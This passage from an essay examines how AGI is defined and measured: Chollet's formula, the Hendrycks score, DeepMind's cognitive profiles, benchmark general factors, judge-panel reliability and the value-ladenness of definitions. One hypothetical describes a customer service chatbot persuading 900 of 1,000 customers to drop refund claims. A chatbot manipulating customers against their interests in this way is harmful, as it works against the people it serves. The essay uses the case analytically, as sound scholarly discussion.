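The average covers all the tasks $T$ that the evaluator chose to include, and $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as sufficient for a task. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, which is the important part, $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the training prepared the system for. $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E$ is the relevant information it got from experience.

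Suppose two students pass the same language exam, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. One already spoke a related language and took a long course, so her prior knowledge is 0.2 and her experience is 0.4. The other had half as much of each. The fraction is 1 for the first student and 2 for the second, so the second counts as more intelligent on this measure, although both reached the same level.

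The remaining symbol, $\omega_T$, is a weight for each task, needed partly because tasks use different scales. Without it, a task with a threshold of 2,000 points would count for far more than one with a threshold of 10. But putting chess and translation on one scale also requires someone to decide how much a given level of skill at chess is worth compared with a given level of skill at translation, and nothing about efficient learning settles that. Weighting all tasks equally would be a decision too. The formula therefore requires a value judgement that it doesn't specify.

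The evaluator also chooses the tasks. Chollet was open about his view that any approach to AGI should be centred on humans, as McPherson explains, and he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to match. Its puzzles require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early in life. ARC leaves out language, social skill and culture so that nobody can do well just by having learned more. That is a good reason to leave them out of a test of learning, but it would be a weaker reason to leave them out of a definition of AGI.

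No one can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either, because it measures knowledge and difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity. ARC replaces it with a much simpler quantity, the share of puzzles a system solves.

### Borrowing the tests that psychologists give to people

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that would let people calculate a score. They define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They choose the tasks using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

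| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer what another person knows | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
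| Long-term memory storage | recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotating it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. In August 2026 the project's page still listed scores for only these two models, so the 57 per cent score does not apply to newer systems.

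The reference class is more demanding than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not merely someone with a college degree, so presumably many graduates would fall short. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks for AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

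Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable. They also had to distribute the 10 points within each domain, and some of the results are odd. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. A natural and responsive voice is worth 3 points, while working out what other people believe is worth 2.

They warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent while getting nothing for long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) instead requires a system's worst result in each family of abilities to reach a threshold, so that a strength in one family cannot hide a weakness in another. Someone still has to choose the families and thresholds.

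Anyone can work out a system's score by hand using the best tests available, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on published questions. But a definition is operationalizable only if competent evaluators would agree, and agreement becomes less certain as they get more freedom in choosing and grading tests.

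Hendrycks and colleagues count some social ability. They say that their general knowledge tasks cover part of empathy, their image tasks cover recognising emotions in faces, and their reasoning tasks cover understanding other minds. Artistic merit counts for almost nothing. The tasks for musical judgement, for example, test whether a system can tell which of two notes is higher or which part of a tune is wrong. Moral judgement is not one of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their list is deliberately not exhaustive and that they are measuring a human level of cognition, not economic value. They also define separate terms for systems that matter for other reasons, such as "Pandemic AI" for a system that could engineer a dangerous pathogen and "Replacement AI" for one that makes human labour obsolete. This is a good answer to the complaint that one vocabulary can't serve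 several purposes, because "AGI" no longer has to express how dangerous or profitable a system is.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend their score to show whether AI systems possess the same underlying abilities as people, not just to serve as a convention. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. They also decline to give full credit for workarounds. A developer can make up for missing long-term memory by giving a system a very long record to read each time, but they call this a "capability contortion" that creates an illusion of generality. They also argue that such methods are expensive and break down on tasks that last for weeks. If so, systems that rely on them would do badly on a test of week-long tasks. Someone with a deflationary definition could use such a test and would have no further reason to care how the system remembered things.

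### Profiles instead of a total

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues also start from research on human cognition but arrive at a different list. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

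Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score but isn't one of these faculties. Burnell and colleagues think people should measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They count attention, metacognition and social cognition as faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat them as separate domains. If psychology dictated the contents of the definition, the two lists would probably be closer.

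Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks that its developers have not seen, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers turn the results into a profile that gives a percentile and a margin of uncertainty for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary systems.

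They do not combine the ten results into a total, so they do not need to weight the faculties. They say a system that lags behind humans on any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, but they do not set a score at which a system becomes an AGI.

Requiring a system to beat the median person on all ten faculties would exclude most of the people whose intelligence is the standard. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it matches may differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would be.

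Burnell and colleagues also take the opposite view to Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to remain neutral about how it gets its results. They recognise that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory. They suggest that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

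Social cognition in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy includes reading facial expressions, reasoning about what others believe, and skills such as cooperation and negotiation, but not moral judgement. The closest entry is the ability to recognise social norms and act on them, but someone can know what a group expects without being able to judge whether the group is right. They would probably exclude much of what people mean by morality for the same reason they exclude alignment, which is that it concerns tendencies rather than abilities. That explains why honesty is missing, but not why moral reasoning is, since moral reasoning is an ability.

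They call the taxonomy's choice of faculties a hypothesis and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

### A general factor in AI test scores

If experts can't agree on how to weight the tests, perhaps the weights can be calculated from the results, as they were for Spearman's *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. He collected results on 14 benchmarks, mostly from the companies' own reports. Companies don't report every test for every model, so he had scores for only 42 per cent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

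His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists typically find in people. The five tests had nearly equal weights.

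Part of the pattern arises because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore estimated the trend over time for each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The general component still accounted for 77 per cent. He also shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. The general component was much stronger in the real data, but he could not confirm a second component.

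The general component also seems to have weakened. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise, after all following the same approach of larger models and more data. Seven models is a small sample for inferring a trend, and he says that small samples make his statistical conclusions provisional.

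This gives some support to a deflationary definition. On these five tests, machines show a regularity like the one behind *g*, so someone proposing a convention for AGI no longer has to guess whether one exists. One number summarises the differences between models quite well. The complaint that weights are arbitrary is also weaker, because changing the weights usually makes little difference to the ranking when tests agree this closely.

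A deflationary definition needs only the shorthand reading of this factor, which Krakauer calls "psychometric *g*". It is less clear whether the factor also has a real cause. Models' scores might be correlated because the models share some general ability, but also because they learn from much of the same text and their developers try to improve on the same benchmarks. Krakauer thinks the evidence is mixed. He cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variation and preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

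But the summary covers only what the tests measure. All five have answers that a program or an answer key can check, so we can't tell from the result whether a model that is good at algebra is also tactful or writes good poems. When Krakauer added just one more academic test, a harder one of general knowledge, the weight of programming in the general component fell from 0.45 to 0.20. Programming scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on that test, though the analysis used only nine models. The Hendrycks score has a similar problem, since GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Weights matter most when a model's scores differ this much between abilities, and a factor derived from tests whose scores correlate can't be used to decide how to weight tests whose scores don't.

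Krakauer also suggests that claims that a model is approaching AGI should be about how benchmark scores correlate. This would make a poor definition because correlations describe a group of systems, and a group of uniformly weak systems could have a very strong general factor. If every system got full marks on every test, scores would not vary and there would be no factor to find. A general factor can help people weight the tests they have selected, but they still have to decide which tests to include and how high a score is enough.

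## The view that wider values belong in the definition, and whether they can be measured

The tests that researchers have so far combined into a score for AGI mostly leave out artistic and moral ability, and only partly cover social ability. Some critics think a definition based on such tests is narrower than what people mean by general intelligence. They need to show that the missing abilities belong in the definition and, if they want it to be testable, that those abilities are measurable.

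### What people mean by general intelligence

A system might be able to do the work of a mathematician, an engineer and a tax lawyer but not be able to tell when a colleague is upset. Most people would call such a system brilliant, but fewer would say its abilities are as broad as a human's.

In 1981 the psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues studied how people use the word "intelligence". They collected examples of intelligent behaviour from people in a library, a railway station and a supermarket, then asked members of the public how typical each example was of an intelligent person. The ratings formed three clusters, which the researchers called practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The social cluster included being sensitive to other people's needs and being honest with oneself and others. Experts on intelligence also rated the behaviours, but their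 ratings produced no separate social cluster.

By Carnap's standard of similarity, this is a good argument for including social ability, but the argument for artistic and moral ability is weaker. Sternberg found in 1985 that people expect creativity and wisdom to accompany intelligence but treat them as separate from it, and people readily accept that a criminal can be brilliant.

A supporter of wider values can appeal to the word "general" instead. Nearly all humans can draw, sing and tell stories to some extent, so a system that can't do these things lacks part of the human range, whatever intelligence is. But most adults draw badly, so this argument supports only a modest requirement, such as drawing as well as the median adult. Checking that would take little or no expert judgment. Artistic merit becomes important only when the system is compared with a more demanding reference class,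 such as the skilled adults in "Levels of AGI".

### Intelligence as performance for an audience

The AI governance researcher Blair Attard-Frost describes intelligence as value-dependent cognitive performance. On this account, someone or something processes information in a particular setting, an audience assesses the result, and the audience's values help determine whether the performance counts as intelligent. Attard-Frost rejects the idea that intelligence is a core ability to which social or artistic skill can be added. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this account as an alternative to current definitions of AGI.

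Attard-Frost gives the example of a customer service chatbot, whose owners would normally measure how well it understands queries and solves problems. Attard-Frost would also consider what the customers, the designers and the people who chose the measures care about. A company might be very pleased with a chatbot that persuades 900 of 1,000 customers to drop their refund claims, even if those customers think it performed terribly.

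On this account, the chatbot's intelligence can change when its audience changes, even if the chatbot does not, just as a comedian can be very good in one country and hopeless in another. This makes "general" intelligence hard to define. No one performs for every audience at once, so an evaluator would have to choose some audiences, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose domains.

A simpler description of the chatbot is that the company and the customers agree about what it did but disagree about whether that was good. An evaluator could report the 900 dropped claims as a measure of persuasive skill and let each side judge it. This works less well for tact or comic timing, because we can't describe success at either without mentioning how people respond. Attard-Frost's account therefore fits some of the wider values better than it fits arithmetic.

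### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

Moral ability raises the harder question of whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing or only finding ways to achieve goals one already has.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the means-only view the instrumentality thesis and find it in the work of several prominent researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the "standard model", in which machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Legg and Hutter's formula provides no way to judge goals, because the environment supplies the rewards and the agent can only earn more or fewer of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On this view, having a worthless goal does not make the agent less intelligent.

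Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could be a form of intelligence. Geudens (2026) argues in a newsletter essay, *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, that it is, because the intelligence of a system that can reconsider its strategy but never its goals is too limited to call general.

Defenders of the means-only view can explain many of the cases that make the wider view attractive. Suppose the director of a charity asks an assistant to print 50,000 leaflets, and the assistant points out that nobody reads leaflets. She seems more intelligent than an assistant who just prints them, and defenders can say this is because she noticed that the leaflets won't raise money, which is reasoning about the means to a goal the director already had. The disagreement is about final goals, like making paperclips.

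Whether judging final goals well is part of intelligence, and whether it can be measured, depends partly on whether such judgements can be correct. If some goals really are worthless, an agent that fails to see this has missed a truth, and that looks like a defect of intelligence. If there is no such truth, a test of judging goals can only measure agreement with a standard that people have chosen. Philosophers have not settled this question. People can use a definition that covers only how well an agent achieves its goals without settling it, which is an advantage in a shared convention.

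The means-only view differs from another of Bostrom's claims, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the two as the same, but the second claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A system might understand why making paperclips doesn't justify destroying a planet, explain it better than any philosopher, and still go on making them because this understanding doesn't change its goals. So someone could include moral understanding in a definition of AGI and still agree with Bostrom that an AGI might have terrible goals.

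Accepting the means-only view also doesn't commit anyone to building machines that can't question their goals. Russell himself argues that developers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that the view encourages developers to build agents that only optimise. They may be right, but their worry is about what people will build, so someone can share it without changing their mind about what intelligence is.

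People on both sides could agree to test moral understanding as an ability, provided that someone can find a way to score it.

### How a panel of judges can agree

No instrument measures tact or artistic merit, so most attempts to measure them rely on judges. The first thing to check is reliability, which is how similar the scores would be if someone repeated the measurement, for instance with different judges.

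Suppose a panel rates 100 paintings for artistic merit, and the ratings of any two judges correlate at 0.4. This is fairly poor agreement. If we measure variation as variance, 40 per cent of the variation in each judge's ratings comes from opinions the judges share and 60 per cent is personal to that judge. When we average ten judges, the shared part stays at 40 but the personal parts mostly cancel out and shrink to a tenth, or 6. The shared part is now 40 out of 46, which gives the average a reliability of 0.87. The general formula, for $k$ judges whose ratings correlate at $r$, is

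$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r} = \frac{10 \times 0.4}{1 + 9 \times 0.4} = 0.87$$

If another ten judges from the same pool rated the paintings, we should expect their average ratings to correlate at about 0.87 with the first panel's. With thirty judges on each panel, the correlation would be 0.95. This is a good answer to the complaint that taste is too subjective to measure, because panel averages can agree closely even when individual judges don't.

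Adding judges makes a panel better at measuring whatever the judges have in common, but the opinions they share may have little to do with merit. Suppose only 10 of the 40 shared parts reflect merit, and the other 30 reflect a liking for neat brushwork that is unrelated to it. One judge's ratings would then correlate with merit at 0.32, the average of ten judges at 0.47, and the average of a million at only 0.5.

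The formula can also hide a dispute about values. Suppose the panel has five traditionalists and five modernists, whose ratings correlate at 0.9 within each camp and not at all between the camps. The average correlation over all 45 pairs of judges is still 0.4, so the formula still gives 0.87. But the two camps have different standards of merit, and the panel's average is a compromise that neither believes in. A panel with a different mix of camps could rank the paintings quite differently.

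### How to tell what a test measures

Besides being reliable, a test must therefore have construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is said to measure. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed this idea in 1955 for qualities that have no accepted measure. We can check a cheap thermometer against a good one, but we have no equally good instrument for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a measure against a network of predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, people's scores should rise before an operation and fall after they take a sedative. If a prediction fails, researchers have to work out whether the questionnaire or their theory of anxiety is wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the abilities of language models as quantities that researchers cannot measure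 directly.

Two especially useful predictions are that scores should correlate strongly with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different qualities (discriminant validity). For example, a test of tact should correlate more strongly with other tests of tact than with tests of vocabulary.

The psychologist Samuel Messick emphasised that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test score. A vocabulary test may be a valid measure of vocabulary but not of intelligence. He also distinguished tests that miss part of the quality they are meant to measure from tests whose scores partly depend on something else. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that people who disagree about whether an algorithm is fair may be disagreeing about what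 fairness is, which better data will not settle. Traditionalists and modernists likewise disagree about what AGI is, so better data will not settle their dispute either.

### Panels that judge creativity

Researchers who study creativity often use the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Judges who know the field look at a set of collages or poems in random order and rate them against each other. They work alone and receive no definition of creativity. Researchers commonly accept a panel reliability of 0.7 or more, which a panel of ten judges reaches when the average correlation between two judges is only 0.19.

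Amabile dealt with validity partly by definition. For practical purposes, she counted a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. This resembles Boring's maxim, with judges in place of tests, and it has a similar drawback. If critics dismiss a painter during her lifetime and the next generation admires her, we want to be able to say that the first critics were wrong, but this definition implies that her paintings became creative after she died.

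Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to make such judgements more specific in *Art or Artifice?* (2024). They wrote 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories and asked ten creative writers to apply them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. We can infer little about current systems from this, because the models were from 2023. The researchers also had language models apply the tests, but none of the models' assessments correlated positively with the experts', so those models could not have replaced the panel.

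### Tests of moral competence

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral competence from moral performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that performance means giving acceptable answers, while competence means giving them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may merely imitate moral reasoning, which is a problem for evaluators who look only at its answers. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they also saw a difficulty in models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one.

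Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test moral reasoning by dividing it into five skills:

- spotting the morally relevant features of a situation
- weighing them
- explaining why they matter
- reaching an overall judgement
- noticing what further information would help

Kilov and colleagues collected answers from six language models and from members of the public, then asked 590 people to compare pairs of answers on each skill. On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any skill, and each did better on at least one. The researchers then prepared 12 new scenarios with the moral features hidden among irrelevant details and asked 586 people to compare the answers. On these, three of the models did significantly worse than the public at spotting the moral features.

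This reversal may have occurred partly because the published scenarios were in the models' training data. It was also fairly small. The best model in the first experiment had an estimated 58 per cent chance of beating the human answer at spotting relevant features, and the worst model in the second had a 41 per cent chance. The human answers were better than typical, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several for each scenario. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might do better.

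It is also unclear how reliable the raters were. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of them agreed on the winner of a comparison. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that this was better than chance, but with eight or nine raters per comparison, choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64 per cent. The raters also didn't significantly prefer the answers of professional philosophers to those of the public on any skill. Kilov and colleagues suggest that the public reasoned about as well as the philosophers, but people who haven't studied ethics may be unable to recognise good moral reasoning. Asking more raters who haven't studied ethics wouldn't show which explanation is right.

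Another approach is to let experts set the standard. For the MoReBench test (Chiu et al., 2025), philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each moral dilemma, and an AI judge checks whether a model's analysis meets them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 13 models scored an average of 70.9 out of 100. They suspected that flawed criteria had lowered the scores, because some combined two requirements or were met only by making a point in a particular way. MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had one language model rewrite the 44 per cent of criteria that it judged too specific, and had another review the changes. The average score rose to 89.3.

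If the pass mark for adequate moral reasoning were 85, every model would have failed before the rewrite and 12 of the 13 would have passed after it. The ranking changed less, with the same three models at the top and the same two at the bottom.

The rewritten test is not clearly better, though. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on it, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Zhu and Lazar think small models may already know enough about moral considerations to do well. But the test may also have become so easy that its scores don't distinguish between models. Zhu and Lazar admit that without human analyses of the same dilemmas, nobody can tell whether a person would meet more or less than 60 per cent of the philosophers' criteria.

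### What current AI benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks come with less evidence than these. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. When two reviewers assessed the same article, the agreement between their judgements about validity was on average about halfway between chance and perfect.

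Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which is a particular problem for measuring social skill. In one benchmark that Bean and colleagues describe, a model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what the speakers believe. A person could answer these questions very well and still be tactless in conversation.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked convergence and discrimination directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of the benchmarks ranked the models. Ethics benchmarks agreed more closely with benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning than with one another, and so did bias benchmarks. One question in a widely used bias test says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer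 "John" because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning.

In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they used the same scoring format. Sharing a format had a stronger effect than being meant to measure the same thing.

We should expect some of the overlap between ethics and reasoning, since it takes reasoning to work out what a situation requires. Desai and colleagues also warn that safety tests may agree only weakly because the qualities they measure don't go together. They mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not go together. Moral ability may be similar if a system can be scrupulously fair and not at all kind. In that case no general factor would underlie it, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give fairness and kindness. Desai and colleagues excluded tests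 that need human evaluators, so their results don't show how well panels would do.

They also found that some tests do measure something distinct. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests could not show whether it also refuses harmless ones, so designers created tests of "over-refusal". The two kinds of test ranked models in strongly opposite orders. Perhaps tests of other social and moral abilities would also work better if their designers defined what they were looking for as precisely.

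If a committee added existing ethics benchmarks to its definition of AGI now, it might mostly be counting reasoning twice. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue more generally in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a claim of general intelligence based on many tests depends on whether each test measures what it is supposed to measure. Adding tests can cover more abilities without making the overall assessment more valid.

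### The precedent of well-being research

Psychologists who study well-being have faced these problems for decades. In one popular questionnaire, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how strongly they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". The test is well validated by the usual standards, since its scores are reliable and correlate with other questionnaires and with what people's friends report.

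In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argue that the usual standards of validation are too narrow. They accept the logic of construct validation, that of weighing all the evidence about a quality together. But they complain that well-being researchers in practice concentrate on correlations and avoid theories of what well-being is, so philosophical reasons count for very little. Researchers can then validate a measure without examining the values behind it.

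Suppose a woman has few rights and little education, has learned to expect nothing better, and reports that she is satisfied with her life. The scale may measure her satisfaction perfectly. Someone who thinks only satisfaction matters and someone who thinks freedom matters too could both accept every correlation in the validation study and still disagree about whether her life is going well.

A test of artistic ability could end up in the same position. Even if a panel of judges were reliable, agreed with other panels and predicted which paintings museums would buy, a critic who thinks museums buy the wrong paintings would have no reason to change her mind. Validation would show that the panel measures something stable, but someone would still have to defend calling it artistic merit. Alexandrova and Mark Fabian have since argued that the people a measure affects should help choose it.

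Well-being researchers have nevertheless produced useful measurements, partly by claiming less for each one. Since 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. It reports the answers separately, so the figures are useful both to people who think well-being is happiness and to people who care more about living a worthwhile life.

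### Levels, profiles and verdicts with reasons

A profile of this kind could let evaluators report on wider values without deciding how much weight to give tact relative to algebra. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give another reason to prefer profiles. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine surprising insight and strange errors within a single domain. If they are right, a single entry for "social cognition" could mislead in the same way as a single score for AGI, and evaluators would have to break it down further.

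Ranked levels require less precision. Judges often find it easier to compare two stories than to give each a mark out of 100. Evaluators could choose a few human stories as fixed examples, perhaps one each by a schoolchild, a good amateur and an established novelist, and ask judges where a system's stories fall among them. This would not require assuming that the gap between the child and the amateur equals the gap between the amateur and the novelist. Keeping the same examples would also help panels in different years apply a similar standard. But someone would first have to rank the examples, and the traditionalists and modernists might disagree on the order.

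When judges disagree about the standard itself, evaluators could publish verdicts with reasons, as many courts do. Suppose seven experts assess a system's moral reasoning, and five find it as good as a thoughtful adult's while two dissent because the system gives too little weight to promises. A reader who cares about promises would learn more from the dissent than from an average of seven marks. This method is slow, and a verdict on one system may not help much with the next. If competent panels kept dividing along the same lines, the definition would not be operationalizable, but people would know what they disagreed about.

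## The view that every definition of AGI carries values

Every definition of AGI carries values, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue, whereas the views described so far treat values as something a definition can include or leave out. They think AGI inherits values both because the concept of intelligence is partly evaluative and because any account of a technology that people hope to build involves a view about what is worth building. As with "Levels of AGI", they object only to hiding these values.

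### Intelligence as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives the example of "open-minded". Calling a judge open-minded describes how she responds to new evidence and also praises her for it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied this idea to intelligence in 2002. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses her definition, on which a concept is thick if people apply it on the basis of facts, draw conclusions from it about what to do, and group things under it because of their interests or values. Intelligence seems to fit this definition. We judge a person's intelligence by what she does, and we treat that judgment as a reason to hire her or take her advice. Diagnosing a rare illness and calming a hostile meeting have little in common, but people value skill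 at both.

A psychologist might object that correlations between test scores, rather than values, determine what belongs to intelligence. Few people care about repeating a string of digits, yet intelligence tests include this task, and scores on it correlate with scores on the other tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that correlations could settle the boundaries only of *g*, the most general level. Researchers still disagree about the number and content of the narrower abilities, which vary with the tests they use, and AI benchmarks mostly measure these narrower abilities.

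The argument from technology is simpler. Companies use "AGI" as the name of something they intend to build, so a definition sets a goal for their engineers and investors. But this holds only where AGI is a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" without suggesting that anyone should build it, and someone who thinks AGI would be a disaster can define it as precisely as an enthusiast can. A law against AGI could use the same definition to describe something to prevent. The values may therefore come from how people use a definition rather than from its wording.

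### Six choices

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their general argument with a survey of definitions. Besides the disputes about judging goals and about measurability, they identify six choices on which definitions differ.

| Choice | One definition | A rival |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work | "Levels of AGI" also counts tasks with social or artistic value |
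| Bodily tasks | Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test is to make coffee in an ordinary American home | "Levels of AGI" does not require a body |
| Process or outcome | "Strong AI", in the philosopher John Searle's sense, requires a real mind | Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent earns |
| Breadth | Goertzel requires the ability to carry knowledge from one context to another | Bostrom's idea of human-level intelligence does not require generality |
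| One or many | Chollet tests single systems | Bostrom also considers the combined intellect of humanity |
| Tasks tested | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasise what language models do well | The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires arithmetic and logical reasoning |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to conflicting values. But people can define a term differently without having conflicting values. A botanist and a customs officer may disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit because they classify plants for different jobs.

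Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, uses a stricter test, under which a choice is value-laden if the evidence does not determine it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit fails this test because it has no morally significant consequences. Choosing thermometers over people's impressions to measure global temperature also fails, because the evidence determines that choice.

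Defining AGI by economic value clearly involves a value judgment. No experiment could show whether looking after one's own children should count, and companies that build towards OpenAI's definition have less reason to work on abilities that nobody pays for.

The choice of whether to require physical tasks also passes the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find it puzzling that Morris and colleagues left these tasks out, since physical tasks seem no harder to assess than mental ones, and they think the omission ranks mental abilities above physical ones. Morris and colleagues may have followed ordinary usage, in which a clumsy person can be highly intelligent. But the choice has consequences whatever their reason was. If a government promises to retrain workers once AGI arrives, and its definition of AGI requires physical tasks, accountants could lose their jobs years before the retraining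 starts.

The disagreement over process and outcome is partly about facts. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield thinks that studying the brain will lead to more useful systems. Experience could show that one of them is wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say this may be a reason to leave process out of definitions, since a definition is a bad way to settle an empirical question. They also ask whom a "useful" system is useful to, which is a fair question, but people with very different purposes could want to know which method works. Their evidence that such choices influence research is thin. They cite a researcher who knew of no grant offers in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI, but funders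 may have had reasons unrelated to definitions of AGI.

Ordinary usage explains much of the disagreement about breadth, because someone who doesn't require generality can stop using the word "general". It is harder to say what kind of breadth matters. Summerfield's examples are people finding their way around a neighbourhood, bargaining at a market and bringing up children, and tests based on these would differ from tests based on a list of professions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that humans are not all good at everything.

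The choice between defining intelligence as individual or collective is easy to overlook. Suppose one copy of a system programs about as well as an average programmer, but 500 copies working together can finish in a week what takes a software company a year. Testing a single copy would not reveal this ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say which kind of intelligence would be better to build, but they suggest that testing systems among other agents, instead of alone, might reveal some harms before release.

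The choice of tasks can also come to matter less as systems improve. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of AGI, they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, which implied that those abilities mattered less than the ones the models had. GPT-5 later received full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks score, so people who disagree about the importance of arithmetic now have less reason to disagree about the systems.

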